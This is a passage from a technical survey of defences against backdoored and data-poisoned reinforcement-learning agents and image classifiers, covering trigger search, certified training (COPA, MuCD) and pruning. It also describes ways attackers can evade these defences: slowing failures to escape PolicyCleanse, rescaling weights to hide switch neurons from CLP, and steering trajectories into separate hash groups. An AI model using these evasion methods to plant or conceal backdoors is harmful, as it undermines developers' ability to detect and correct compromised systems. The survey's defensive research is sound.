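so that feature $j$ survives with probability $\theta_j$. It adjusts the probabilities to blank out as much of the state as possible while the agent's action stays the same. If the agent still makes its fatal move when it can see only nine pixels in a corner, those pixels are probably the trigger. When the trigger is an opponent's sequence of moves, the surviving features are the ones that describe the opponent's body, and SHINE stores their average values step by step.

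The defender then retrains the policy in the operating environment. Write $\hat J$ for the return there, $J$ for the return in a clean environment, $\pi$ for the original policy and $\hat\pi$ for the retrained one. The guarantee of improvement rests on a known result about policy updates:

$$\hat J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; L_\pi(\hat\pi) - C \max_s D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

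Here $L_\pi(\hat\pi)$ estimates the new policy's return from the states that the old policy visits, and $C$ is a constant. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. If $\hat\pi=\pi$, the right-hand side equals $\hat J(\pi)$, so a retrained policy that raises the right-hand side must have a higher return than the original. This guarantee doesn't depend on the restored trigger, so it applies equally to plain retraining in the same environment. It doesn't establish how large the improvement is or whether the backdoor is gone.

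The other guarantee limits the damage in a clean environment. Yuan and colleagues state it as

$$|J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)| \;\le\; C \max_{s\ \text{clean}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The bound is too strong in this form. Take an agent with one state and two actions, with rewards 1 and 0, that chooses each half the time. If retraining raises the probability of the better action to 0.51, the reward per step changes by 0.01 and the divergence is 0.0002. If the probability rises only to 0.501, the reward changes by 0.001 and the divergence is 0.000002. The divergence shrinks a hundredfold while the change in reward shrinks tenfold, so no fixed $C$ works for every policy. A bound proportional to the square root of the divergence does hold. Small changes on clean states therefore still mean small losses, but the guarantee is weaker than the paper's.

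The algorithm also departs from the theory by limiting the average divergence instead of the maximum, and by using its own estimate of the trigger to identify clean states. If the estimate is wrong, the algorithm may treat poisoned states as clean and constrain the agent to keep its backdoored behaviour there. When Yuan and colleagues put the trigger on every state, leaving SHINE no clean states to use, the retrained Breakout agent scored 20.4 in the clean game instead of 25.4.

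The results were nevertheless good. The table gives scores for the Atari games and win rates for the contests. Plain retraining means running PPO in the operating environment without looking for a trigger.

| Task | Operating: original | Operating: plain retraining | Operating: SHINE | Clean: original | Clean: plain retraining | Clean: SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
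| Breakout | 16.4 | 20.4 | 28.6 | 22.3 | 21.8 | 25.4 |
| Space Invaders | 108 | 639 | 833 | 685 | 723 | 835 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.9% | 27.8% | 48.2% | 49.8% | 38.4% | 49.5% |
| Sumo | 10.4% | 23.6% | 32.4% | 29.3% | 23.5% | 33.5% |
| Run to Goal, four-legged bodies | 16.2% | 37.6% | 52.4% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 52.9% |

Other groups have had mixed success with SHINE. Chen and colleagues used the official code and exchanged several emails with SHINE's first author, but could not match the published Atari results. The method worked for Yu and colleagues, whose repaired Breakout agent scored 571 with the trigger present, up from 33 before the repair.

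To use SHINE, the defender needs the policy network and each episode's states, actions and total reward. SHINE works only if the attacker caused some of the failures. In Pong, 20 failed and 180 successful episodes were enough to reconstruct the trigger almost perfectly. Yuan and colleagues call the defence "postmortem" and acknowledge that the first failures can be damaging in critical applications. A driving policy, for example, might have to crash twenty times before SHINE could repair it.

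### Planted triggers and ordinary weaknesses

A clean agent can also lose badly to an opponent that has learned its weak points. If a search reports such a weakness as a trigger, the defender may reject a clean agent or accuse an honest supplier.

Guo and colleagues reply that their searches found no trigger in any benign agent. Chen and colleagues report the same, and found none in 100,000 further episodes in which they added random noise to the reward. One reason may be that the probing opponent makes only 10 moves and then stands still, which gives it little chance to exploit a weakness that takes a whole match to expose. Longer probing would catch slower triggers but would probably also turn up more ordinary weaknesses.

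As a second piece of evidence, Chen and colleagues report that the moves they found resemble the planted trigger. In the humanoid race, the average distance between found and planted sequences was 2.5, compared with 3.7 between the planted sequence and a clean agent's ordinary moves. In the four-legged race, the distances were 1.9 and 2.4. The found moves are closer to the trigger than ordinary moves are, but still not close to it. The comparison also omits the most relevant sequences, those that would defeat a clean agent.

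The two kinds of weakness cannot always be clearly separated. In sumo matches run by Guo and colleagues, almost any unusual move could bring down a backdoored agent, even a move by an untrained probing opponent. The researchers think the agent had adapted too closely to normal opponents while learning to hide its backdoor. In such cases, the search correctly identifies the agent as backdoored but finds a side effect of the backdoor instead of the attacker's trigger.

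The distinction matters less for repair, since a defender would want to fix any short sequence of moves that makes a robot fall. SHINE faces the same question when some failures have nothing to do with a trigger. Yuan and colleagues argue that the mask keeps only a few features that the failed steps share, which should filter out ordinary mistakes. Their more persuasive evidence is that an unnecessary repair does little harm. When they applied SHINE to clean agents, the Breakout score in the clean game fell from 27.5 to 26.3 and the win rate in You Shall Not Pass rose from 51.2% to 51.5%.

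### Long triggers and inexact simulators

The number of possible sequences to search grows exponentially with the length of the trigger. If an opponent has four moves to choose from, there are 256 sequences of four moves and about $10^{15}$ sequences of 25. Guo and colleagues nevertheless found that PolicyCleanse detected long triggers more often than short ones. The trained agents responded to sequences of a different length from the one the attacker had chosen. Four-legged agents with a 25-step trigger reacted most strongly to 40 steps of it. Such an agent may stumble after only part of the trigger, and the drop in reward would then guide the search towards the rest.

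An attacker could train the agent to respond only to the complete trigger sequence. The reward would then stay flat until the last move, so PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse would have nothing to guide their searches. The agent would be harder to train, because it would have to learn to ignore 24 correct moves out of 25. Chen and colleagues admit that tree search cannot guarantee finding a rare trigger, and recommend repeating it with different random seeds. That helps with triggers the search sometimes finds, such as the rare wireless one, but not with a 25-move sequence of this kind.

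The search can also find only triggers that the simulator can reproduce. If a real robot's backdoor responds to a flickering lamp and the simulator has no lamps, the search will not find it. Chen and colleagues claim that their method tolerates moderate simulator errors, but they did not test this on a simulator whose physics differed from the environment where the agent would run. Their robustness tests changed the reward, by adding noise or by giving it only at the end of a game, and detection remained high in both cases.

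### When the reward looks normal

Yu and colleagues object that the reward may look normal while a backdoor is active, so every defence that uses reward to test for triggers can miss it. They cite Q-Incept, but its bounded rewards only hide the poisoning in the training records, and the agent's return can still collapse once the trigger appears. In their own test with such an attack, SHINE's recovery rate was 0.72, against 1.07 for ordinary attacks. The attack must have reduced the return for there to be any loss to recover. The test therefore shows that SHINE is less effective against this attack, but it is not an example of a backdoor with a normal return.

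The objection is stronger for a targeted backdoor whose chosen action reduces the agent's reward only slightly. Suppose the agent earns 2 per step and the planted action lowers this by 0.3. Over the 50 steps that PolicyCleanse measures, the agent loses 15, about half the 30 that the threshold requires in the earlier example. Over 200 steps it would lose 60, if it kept taking the planted action for that long. If the random variation in each step were independent, the threshold would only double, to about 59, so the search would just detect the backdoor.

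Chen and colleagues' wireless tests show that detection depends on the size of the loss the trigger causes. When phones were far from the base station and already had weak connections, 72% of searches found the trigger. Detection was harder when phones were nearby, because strong signals masked the trigger's effect.

Yuan and colleagues argue that an attack which doesn't significantly reduce the agent's total reward has failed, and is not very valuable to defend against. That is fair if the attacker wants the agent to lose games, but it doesn't cover an attacker who wants something the reward doesn't measure, such as making a network controller quietly give one customer better service than the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that defenders write their own tests for unacceptable outcomes and add them to the reward, as their paper did for falls and dropped connections. This extends the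 search only to harms the defender has thought of.

Guo and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about PolicyCleanse and makes the agent fail slowly. The attacker repeatedly adjusts how fast the planted behaviour loses reward and runs PolicyCleanse on the result, until the search no longer finds anything. This took 10 to 13 rounds per contest and evaded detection in all four contests. However, the trigger became at least 19.6% less effective, and in three of the contests the agent lost hardly more often than a benign one. Agents also took 14% to 59% longer to fail, which gives a human supervisor more time to step in. Guo and colleagues attribute part of the drop in effectiveness to the agent's network, which has limited memory and may forget that it has seen the trigger before it has finished failing. A policy with a longer memory might not lose as much effectiveness.

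## Training on logs with a bounded share of poison

Searching for a trigger takes an environment or a simulator, which a developer who trains an agent from a log often lacks. Some methods need only the log. The developer assumes that the attacker could have altered any record, but altered at most a known number of them, and trains the agent in a way that limits how much that many altered records can affect it.

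The result can come with a certificate, which is a proof that the learned behaviour cannot change by more than a stated amount. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the training method, $D$ the log without poison, and $\tilde D$ any log that an attacker could make from it with at most $r$ changes. An action certificate for a state $s$ proves that

$$\mathcal{M}(\tilde D)(s) = \mathcal{M}(D)(s) \quad \text{for every such } \tilde D,$$

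so the agent acts there as it would have acted without the attack. A return certificate proves that $J(\mathcal{M}(\tilde D)) \ge J_r$ for a stated lower limit $J_r$.

The developer has only the log they received, which may already be poisoned. An action certificate computed on that log is still useful. If the attacker made at most $r$ changes, the clean log is within $r$ changes of the poisoned one, so training on either log gives the certified action.

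### Fifty policies and a vote

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, built the first practical certificates for offline reinforcement learning. They adapted a method for classifiers that splits the training data:

1. A hash function assigns each trajectory to one of $u$ groups. For Atari games, it adds up every pixel value in the trajectory and takes the remainder after dividing by $u$.
2. An ordinary offline algorithm trains a separate policy on each group.
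3. At every step of play the $u$ policies vote, and the agent takes the action with the most votes.

A trajectory's group must depend only on the trajectory itself. If the developer assigned trajectories to groups in rotation, one extra trajectory near the start of the log would shift all the later ones into other groups and change every policy. With the hash, adding or removing one trajectory affects only one group, and therefore at most one vote.

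Suppose 50 policies vote 31 to 19 for braking over accelerating. At worst, each poisoned group moves one vote from braking to accelerating, which narrows the margin of 12 by 2. Five poisoned groups leave 26 to 24, six leave 25 to 25, and seven make it 24 to 26. A fixed rule breaks ties, for example by putting the actions in order. If ties go to braking, the vote withstands six poisoned groups, and if they go to accelerating, it withstands five. In general, the number of changes that the vote withstands is

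$$K = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - \max_{a'\neq a}\big(n_{a'} + \mathbb{1}[a' \text{ wins ties against } a]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $n_a$ is the number of votes for the winning action $a$. This gives $\lfloor 12/2 \rfloor = 6$ and $\lfloor 11/2 \rfloor = 5$ for the two tie-breaking rules.

Wu and colleagues count an added trajectory as one change and a replaced trajectory as two, since the original leaves its group and the replacement may land in another. Six changes therefore allow six added trajectories or three replaced ones, and five allow five added or two replaced. Several poisoned trajectories that land in the same group affect only one vote, but an attacker who knows the hash can adjust the pixels until each trajectory lands in a different group.

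The certificate also covers a state with a trigger in it, because it depends only on the vote count, and the developer doesn't need to know the trigger. Suppose policies trained on a clean log would vote 40 to 10 for braking on a camera image with a white square in the corner. An attacker who has poisoned five groups can change at most five votes, which makes the result 35 to 15 at worst, and the car still brakes. The agent could also check the votes at every step and switch to a safe action whenever the margin is too narrow for the assumed amount of poison.

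The certificate guarantees that, on a stamped image, the policy takes the same action it would have learned from a clean log. If the stamped square hides a pedestrian, a policy trained on a clean log may not brake either.

### How much poison the vote tolerates

A unanimous vote of 50 policies withstands at most 25 changes, however large the log is. The log for the game Freeway had 121,892 trajectories, so 25 changes are 0.02% of it. The log for Breakout, another game, had 209,049 trajectories, so 25 changes are 0.01% of it.

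Most votes were split. With 50 groups and a standard learning algorithm, the average tolerance was 16.8 changes in Freeway, 7.2 in a simulated motorway task and 2.1 in Breakout. The policies disagree most in what Wu and colleagues call bottleneck states, such as when the ball is close to the paddle in Breakout. A wrong move also does the most damage in these states, so an attacker would probably target them.

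Adding votes over several recent steps can widen a narrow margin. In one example from the paper, six policies split 3 to 3 on the current state, so a single poisoned group could change the action. Over the last seven steps, the same policies had cast 36 votes to 6, so even two poisoned groups could not change the action. This works if the right action rarely changes, as in Freeway. In Breakout, the paddle has to change direction often, and adding votes over four steps reduced the average score from 60 to 15.

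The developer can also tolerate more poison by making more groups. If each group has $m$ trajectories, a log of $N$ trajectories gives $N/m$ votes, and even a unanimous vote tolerates poison in at most a fraction $1/(2m)$ of the trajectories. To tolerate poison in 10% of the trajectories, the developer would have to train each policy on no more than five trajectories.

### Certifying the return

To bound the return, COPA has to consider every game the attacker could bring about. Suppose three actions have 25, 15 and 10 votes, and ties go to the leading action. With up to five poisoned groups, only the leading action can win. With six, the second action can also win, and with eight, so can the third. COPA follows each possible action through the environment and reports the lowest return on any branch.

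The number of branches grows exponentially, so two possible actions at each of 30 steps could lead to about a billion different games. The search also needs an environment in which the same action always has the same result. Wu and colleagues certified only the first 400 steps of Freeway and 75 steps of Breakout. Without poisoning, their agent earned 4 and 2 points in those steps.

A return certificate protects less against backdoors than an action certificate does. Its search starts at the ordinary starting state and visits only states that the clean environment can produce, whereas a backdoored agent fails when the trigger is present.

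### Adding noise to training

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses noise instead of separate groups. Its method, MuCD, works for continuous actions and random environments, which COPA's return certificate cannot handle.

Poison can be counted by trajectory or by transition. In trajectory-level poisoning, the attacker interferes during data collection, where one altered step affects everything that follows, so a whole trajectory counts as one change. In transition-level poisoning, the attacker edits the data after collection, and each altered record counts as one change.

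The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a technique for stopping published results from revealing whether any one person's data were included. During training, the algorithm repeatedly draws a random batch of records and calculates how each would change the network's weights. It shortens any change that exceeds a fixed length $C$, then adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ before updating the weights. No record can move the weights far, and the noise hides most of the movement it causes. For a trajectory-level guarantee, the algorithm limits the total change from each trajectory instead.

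Take any set $S$ of possible policies, such as all those that brake in a given state. Let $P(S)$ be the probability that training on one log produces a policy in $S$, and $P'(S)$ the same probability for any other log that differs from it by at most $r$ changes. The training method guarantees that

$$P'(S) \le e^{\epsilon} P(S) + q.$$

The number $\epsilon$ increases with $r$ and decreases with more noise, and $q$ is a small allowance for rare events.

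Suppose 90% of training runs on a clean log would produce a policy that brakes in some state, and 10% would produce one that accelerates. If we ignore $q$, poison can at worst reduce the braking share to $0.9\,e^{-\epsilon}$ and raise the accelerating share to $0.1\,e^{\epsilon}$. Braking remains the more likely choice as long as $\epsilon$ is below $\tfrac12\ln 9 \approx 1.10$. The developer searches for the largest $r$ that meets this condition. In practice, the developer estimates these shares from 50 policies trained with independent noise. Even if all 50 brake, a calculation with the paper's method for three actions shows only that the true share is above about 85%.

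For returns between 0 and $b$, the corresponding bound is

$$J(\tilde\pi) \;\ge\; e^{-\epsilon}\big(J(\pi) - bq\big),$$

where $\pi$ comes from the clean log and $\tilde\pi$ from the poisoned one. With $b=100$, $J(\pi)=80$, $\epsilon=0.5$ and $q=0.001$, the return cannot fall below 48.5. To guarantee half of the clean return, $\epsilon$ must be no more than about 0.69.

The same inequality holds for the return with any trigger present, because it applies to any quantity computed from the trained policy. A poisoned agent therefore earns at least a fixed fraction of what a clean agent would earn with that trigger. The developer cannot calculate the clean agent's return without knowing the trigger, but if the trigger hardly affects a clean policy, that return is close to what the clean agent earns without it.

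The size of the certificate also depends on the privacy accounting method. Liu and colleagues mainly use Rényi differential privacy, which tracks the effect of noise over many training steps more precisely than the older method. In Freeway at $\sigma=2$, the average tolerance per state was 58.7 poisoned trajectories with Rényi differential privacy and 0.7 with the older method. A small certificate may therefore reflect a weak proof rather than a fragile agent.

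### Seven per cent against 0.008 per cent

The abstract of the 2025 paper compares the share of poisoned trajectories at which MuCD and COPA can still guarantee at least half of the return. For Freeway, the share is 7.17% for MuCD and 0.008% for COPA. For Breakout, the shares are 2.05% and 0.0075%. Most of the gap comes from the size of the logs.

Liu and colleagues used 976 trajectories for Freeway and 3,648 for Breakout. COPA's share of 0.008% must refer to a different Freeway log, because 0.008% of 976 is less than a tenth of one trajectory. It fits the log of 121,892 trajectories that Wu and colleagues used. Comparing numbers of trajectories is therefore fairer than comparing shares.

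| Game | MuCD: share | MuCD: trajectories | COPA: share | COPA: trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 7.17% | 70 | 0.008% | about 10 |
| Breakout | 2.05% | 75 | 0.0075% | about 16 |

MuCD therefore tolerates about seven times as many poisoned trajectories in Freeway and five times as many in Breakout. The game lengths also differ, because COPA's figures cover only the short stretches of play that its search can handle.

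Liu and colleagues also compared the action certificates of MuCD and COPA in the same setting. In Freeway, MuCD withstood an average of 58.7 poisoned trajectories per state and COPA 10.1, with nearly equal scores. In Breakout, the averages were 7.6 and 6.6.

On Half-Cheetah, Liu and colleagues tested MuCD with attacks that falsified the rewards in some trajectories. With 10% of the trajectories altered, the certificate guaranteed a return of 48.8, and the agent earned 68.5 under the more harmful attack. With 20% altered, the guarantee was 23.2 and the agent earned 61.0. With no trajectories altered, it earned 87.0. These attacks were much weaker than the worst case in the proof, and none used a trigger.

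### An error that no learner can avoid

Neither method shows how much of the loss is unavoidable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lower bound for linear environments, where $d$ known features of the state and action determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state. If the attacker can replace a share $p$ of the records, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

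$$d\,H\,p,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. More data does not remove this error.

The proof relies on some actions being rare in the data. Take a task with 100 combinations of state and action, rewards of 0 or 1, and an attacker who can alter 0.1% of the log. At least one combination makes up no more than 1% of the records, so the attacker can alter a tenth of those and raise their average reward by 0.1. Suppose the log now shows this combination with an average reward 0.05 higher than its best rival's. Its true average may be 0.05 higher, or it may be 0.05 lower and the attack added 0.1. Whichever the learner believes, it loses 0.05 per step in one of the two cases, or 5 points over 100 steps.

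The return cannot exceed $H$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound allows nearly all of it to be lost once $d$ reaches about $1/p$, which is ten features with 10% poison. This is the worst case over all linear environments, and a particular environment may be much easier. The result is about the return in the clean environment, which a well-hidden backdoor does not reduce.

Zhang and colleagues also give algorithms that come close to this limit. They work backwards from the last step of the episode, estimating the value of each action with a regression that tolerates some false data. If the log covers every relevant direction of the feature space well, the developer does not need to know $p$. Real logs seldom do, and for these the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the value of poorly covered actions. The size of the penalty depends on $p$, so the developer must know $p$ or a tight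 upper bound on it.

When coverage is incomplete, any algorithm needs an upper bound on the share of poisoned records. Suppose a log has 1,000 patients, of whom 900 received treatment B, which worked half the time, and 100 received treatment A, which worked 75% of the time. If the log is clean, the developer should choose A. But if an attacker altered 5% of the records, A may really work only 25% of the time, with 50 failures rewritten as successes. The log looks the same in both cases. A developer who knows that the attacker altered at most 1% can calculate that A works at least 65% of the time and choose it safely. An agent that could treat patients itself would try A on more of them.

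*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) extended this line of work beyond linear environments. Its algorithm gives less weight to uncertain samples, and in the linear case the error from corruption matches the known lower bound. The algorithm still assumes the developer knows the total amount of corruption.

### Whole trajectories and scattered records

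Whether a certificate applies depends on how the poison is spread across trajectories as well as on the poisoning rate. Gong and colleagues scattered their BAFFLE poison over 10% of the records, which leaves practically no trajectory of 1,000 steps clean. Splitting such a log into 50 groups would leave 10% poison in each. The policy trained on each group would learn the backdoor, and all 50 policies might vote for the planted action when the trigger appears. COPA's formula would then give the highest possible tolerance, 25 changes, although the attacker had changed practically every trajectory.

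The table applies the certificates to a log the size of the Freeway one, with 976 trajectories of about 2,050 records each. MuCD's trajectory-level limit there is 70 trajectories. Liu and colleagues report that the transition-level limit is about ten times that number, which would be about 700 records. The other figures are rough calculations that assume the attacker chooses records or trajectories at random.

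| Poison in the log | Records altered (limit about 700) | Trajectories touched (limit 70) | COPA groups touched, of 50 (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025% of records, scattered | 500 | 390 | 50 |
| 5% of records, in whole trajectories | 100,000 | 49 | 31 |
| 5% of records, scattered | 100,000 | 976 | 50 |
| 10% of records, scattered | 200,000 | 976 | 50 |

MuCD's transition-level certificate covers up to 700 poisoned records, or 0.035% of the log. That would be just enough to cover scattered poison at TrojDRL's rate of 0.025%, though TrojDRL poisoned a live training run, not a log. The trajectory-level certificate would cover poison at 5% if it were packed into whole trajectories. Neither certificate would cover scattered poison at the 5% used in *CS-GBA* or the 10% used in BAFFLE.

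An attack that exceeds the certified limits may still fail. COPA counts a group as compromised if it contains a single poisoned trajectory, but one bad trajectory among thousands is unlikely to plant a backdoor. The noise in MuCD may also weaken backdoors outside its certificate. Testing BAFFLE against agents trained with COPA or MuCD would show how much protection remains beyond the certified limits.

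### The price in performance and compute

Both methods make the agent worse at its ordinary task because COPA trains each policy on a fraction of the log and MuCD disturbs every update. The table gives average scores without poisoning. The studies used different logs and episode lengths, so only figures from the same study are comparable.

| Study and task | Ordinary training | Defended |
|---|---|---|
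| Wu and colleagues, Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Wu and colleagues, Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 |
| Wu and colleagues, motorway driving | 28.9 | 29.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, Freeway, $\sigma=2$ | 20.1 | 16.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, Breakout, $\sigma=1.5$ | 385.4 | 320.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, Half-Cheetah, $\sigma=2$ | 96.5 | 87.0 |

The Breakout scores in the 2022 study varied so much between runs that the size of the drop is uncertain. Stronger protection lowers the score further. Raising the noise in Breakout from 1.5 to 2 roughly doubled the number of poisoned trajectories that MuCD withstood per state, from 7.6 to 16.9, but reduced the score to 268.4. With C51, an algorithm that learns the whole distribution of returns, the same noise reduced the score from 389.3 to 102.7.

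Both methods also require training about 50 policies instead of one. Wu and colleagues gave each policy as many updates as a single policy trained on the whole log, so training took about 50 times as much compute, although the runs can be done in parallel. Playing is also slower. With a variant of COPA that chooses how many recent steps to count, an episode of up to 1,000 steps took 79 seconds instead of 2.5 in Freeway, and 108 seconds instead of 2 in Breakout. This delay of about a tenth of a second per step might be too long for a robot unless it runs the policies in parallel.

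### Where the bound could come from

A developer cannot determine from the log how much of it is poisoned, as the example of the two treatments shows. Filtering methods can flag suspicious records, but the attacker may have altered more records than they flag. The bound has to come from knowledge of how the data reached the developer.

A hash published by an honest collector is a better defence than a certificate against edits to a finished file, because it does not reduce performance and a match makes transition-level protection against those edits unnecessary. The hash does not detect poison introduced during collection.

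A platform that pools data could limit how much each contributor uploads. If every account may supply five trajectories and an attacker can control at most ten accounts, they can poison at most 50 trajectories, which MuCD's certificate for Freeway would cover. But the developer has to trust the estimate of ten accounts. If the attacker opens 100, the certificate no longer holds, and the developer can't tell this from the training run or the votes. Wu and colleagues warn users not to rely on their guarantee when an attacker can change many trajectories or the training algorithm itself. Tampered training code, for example, could plant the same backdoor in all 50 policies.

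If the log records who supplied each trajectory, the developer could group the data by contributor instead of by hash. COPA's argument would still hold, provided that an attacker cannot submit data under somebody else's name. A malicious contributor could then corrupt only one vote, whether they supplied ten trajectories or a tenth of the log, and scattering the poison would not help them. With 50 contributors, a vote of 31 to 19 would withstand five or six malicious ones. Wu and colleagues did not test this arrangement. It would probably produce closer votes, because each policy would be trained only on the situations its contributor had recorded, and the policies would disagree more often in others.

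## Filtering data and repairing weights without trusted data

Several defences for image classifiers need no clean data but, unlike certified training, don't come with a proof that they work. Some rely on common signs of a backdoor, such as neurons that react too strongly or training samples that the network learns too quickly. Others compare the suspect network with a second model that the defender trusts. The experiments behind these methods all use image classifiers, so we mostly have to infer whether the methods would work on a reinforcement learning policy. Experiments on backdoored agents provide evidence about some steps of that inference.

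### Removing channels that react too strongly

A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, processes a picture in layers, and each layer produces a stack of maps called channels. In a backdoored network, a small patch has to change the output a lot, so some channels probably react to it very strongly. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) looks for these channels using only the weights.

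The Lipschitz constant of a channel is the largest possible ratio between a change in the channel's output and the change in the picture that caused it. It is hard to compute exactly, but for channel $k$ in layer $l$ it cannot exceed

$$\lVert w_k^{(l)} \rVert \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big).$$

Here $w_k^{(l)}$ holds the weights that lead into the channel, $W^{(i)}$ holds the weights of an earlier layer, and $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which a set of weights can stretch its input. The product is the same for every channel in a layer, so the defender can leave it out and compare the channels' own weights. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) removes channel $k$ if

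$$\sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big) > \mu^{(l)} + u\, s^{(l)},$$

where $W_k^{(l)}$ is the channel's weights arranged as a matrix, and $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of these values across the layer. The defender chooses only the number $u$. Many image networks follow each convolution with batch normalisation, a step that rescales every channel, and CLP merges the two steps before it computes the values.

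With $u=3$ on CIFAR-10, CLP reduced the average attack success rate over seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. It took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor. Zheng and colleagues also tested their premise on a BadNets patch by measuring how much each channel changed when they added the real trigger. The channels that changed most usually had an abnormally high bound.

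Later results for CLP are weaker. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) report that the scores used by CLP and similar pruning methods often agree poorly with the changes that a real trigger causes. Their own method needs clean data. In *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested CLP against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and found an average attack success rate of 34.6% after pruning. For a trigger blended into the whole image, the rate was 76.3%, compared with the 1.9% that Zheng and colleagues had reported.

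A client who has downloaded a policy could run CLP without data or an environment. However, policies that read a game screen usually have only a few convolutional layers for CLP to examine, and policies that read joint positions usually have none. The formula also works for fully connected layers, where the defender would compare the lengths of the neurons' incoming weight vectors, but it is untested whether backdoor neurons stand out there.

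CLP is also limited in small layers. In a layer of $K$ channels, no value can lie more than $\sqrt{K-1}$ standard deviations above the mean, so with $u=3$ CLP cannot remove anything from a layer of ten channels or fewer. If $m$ channels in a 32-channel layer carry the backdoor with equally high values and the rest have equal low values, the backdoor channels lie $\sqrt{(32-m)/m}$ standard deviations above the mean. This is 3.1 for three channels and 2.6 for four, so CLP would remove the backdoor channels if there were three but not if there were four.

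The defender also has to choose $u$ without knowing the trigger. Zheng and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, and the best value for VGG-16, an older network design, was about 9. A defender with an environment could lower $u$ until the agent's return begins to fall, much as Fine-Pruning does with accuracy. But in a humanoid robot, for example, this may remove useful neurons before it reaches the backdoor, since the robot has to react sharply to small changes in balance.

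An attacker who can edit weights can evade the test. If a neuron uses the standard ReLU activation, dividing its incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the policy's actions unchanged but divides the neuron's score by 10. The larger outgoing weights may raise scores in the next layer, if CLP examines that layer. This rescaling could hide the switch neuron that Vyas and colleagues planted in a finished policy.

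### Unlearning what the network learns first

A developer who still has the poisoned training data can use it as well as the weights. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures examine the finished network, while *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) examines the course of training. A rule such as "white square means ship" is much easier to learn than what a ship looks like. When Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, the average loss on the poisoned pictures fell almost to zero within two epochs for six of the attacks, while the loss on clean pictures fell steadily.

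Picking out the samples with the lowest loss is not enough, because many clean pictures become easy too. After 20 epochs of ordinary training with a BadNets trigger, only 26% of the 1% of samples with the lowest loss were poisoned. Li and colleagues therefore change the training loss for the first 20 epochs to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\ell - c)\,\ell\,\big], \qquad c = 0.5,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one sample. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the sample's label a probability of about 61%. When a sample's loss falls below this level, the sign flips and training pushes the loss up again. This holds back the clean pictures, but the loss on poisoned ones falls so quickly that they still end up lowest. With this change, every sample in the isolated 1% was poisoned, on all three datasets tested.

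Training then continues as usual for 60 epochs on the full dataset, to recover accuracy. In the last 20 epochs, the network minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{isolated}}[\ell],$$

so it keeps learning from the rest of the data while its loss on the isolated samples rises. This second step is essential. When Li and colleagues threw away the isolated 1% and retrained from scratch, the BadNets attack still worked 100% of the time, because the remaining data contained nine tenths of the poison. Unlearning with the same 1% reduced it to 3.0%. A few samples are enough because they all link the same trigger to the same class, and weakening that link weakens it for every other poisoned sample.

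Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence cut the average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. With half the data poisoned, it still reduced BadNets' success rate to 5.0%, but with 70% poisoned, two of four attacks still had success rates above 60%. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed part of this. On four attacks that Li and colleagues had also tested, the success rate after the defence was between 0.4% and 5.2%. It was 81.2% for WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, and 100% for GCB, which uses unaltered pictures as triggers and whose poisoned samples are probably no easier to learn than clean ones. The average over eleven attacks was 43.7%.

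For agents, the closest match to classification is behavioural cloning with a fixed list of actions. The logged action serves as the label, and the loss, $-\log \pi(a\mid s)$, keeps the same meaning throughout training. A targeted backdoor should then show up early, as it does in a classifier, though this is an inference. It wouldn't extend easily to BAFFLE, whose planted action varies with the state, so the isolated records would not all share one action that the policy could unlearn.

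The signal is weaker when the agent learns values. The loss on a record is then the squared gap between the network's estimate and a moving target, the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and all estimates start at zero. The first target is 1. If the network fits each target perfectly, the next is 1.99, then 2.97, and so on towards 100. After $n$ passes over the log, the gap is $0.99^n$, so the squared gap is still 0.90 after five passes and 0.13 after 100. This loss measures how far the reward has spread through the estimates and is a poor guide to how easy the record is to learn.

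The order may even reverse at the start of training. A record with no reward, followed by a state whose estimated value is also near zero, has a low loss from the beginning, while a planted record with a high reward starts with a large error. The 1% of records with the lowest loss could then be uneventful clean ones, and the defence would make the agent unlearn ordinary behaviour. Wang and colleagues' observation that an offline record has no fixed label supports the first half of this argument. The effect on Anti-Backdoor Learning is a prediction that could be checked by running the defence on a BAFFLE log.

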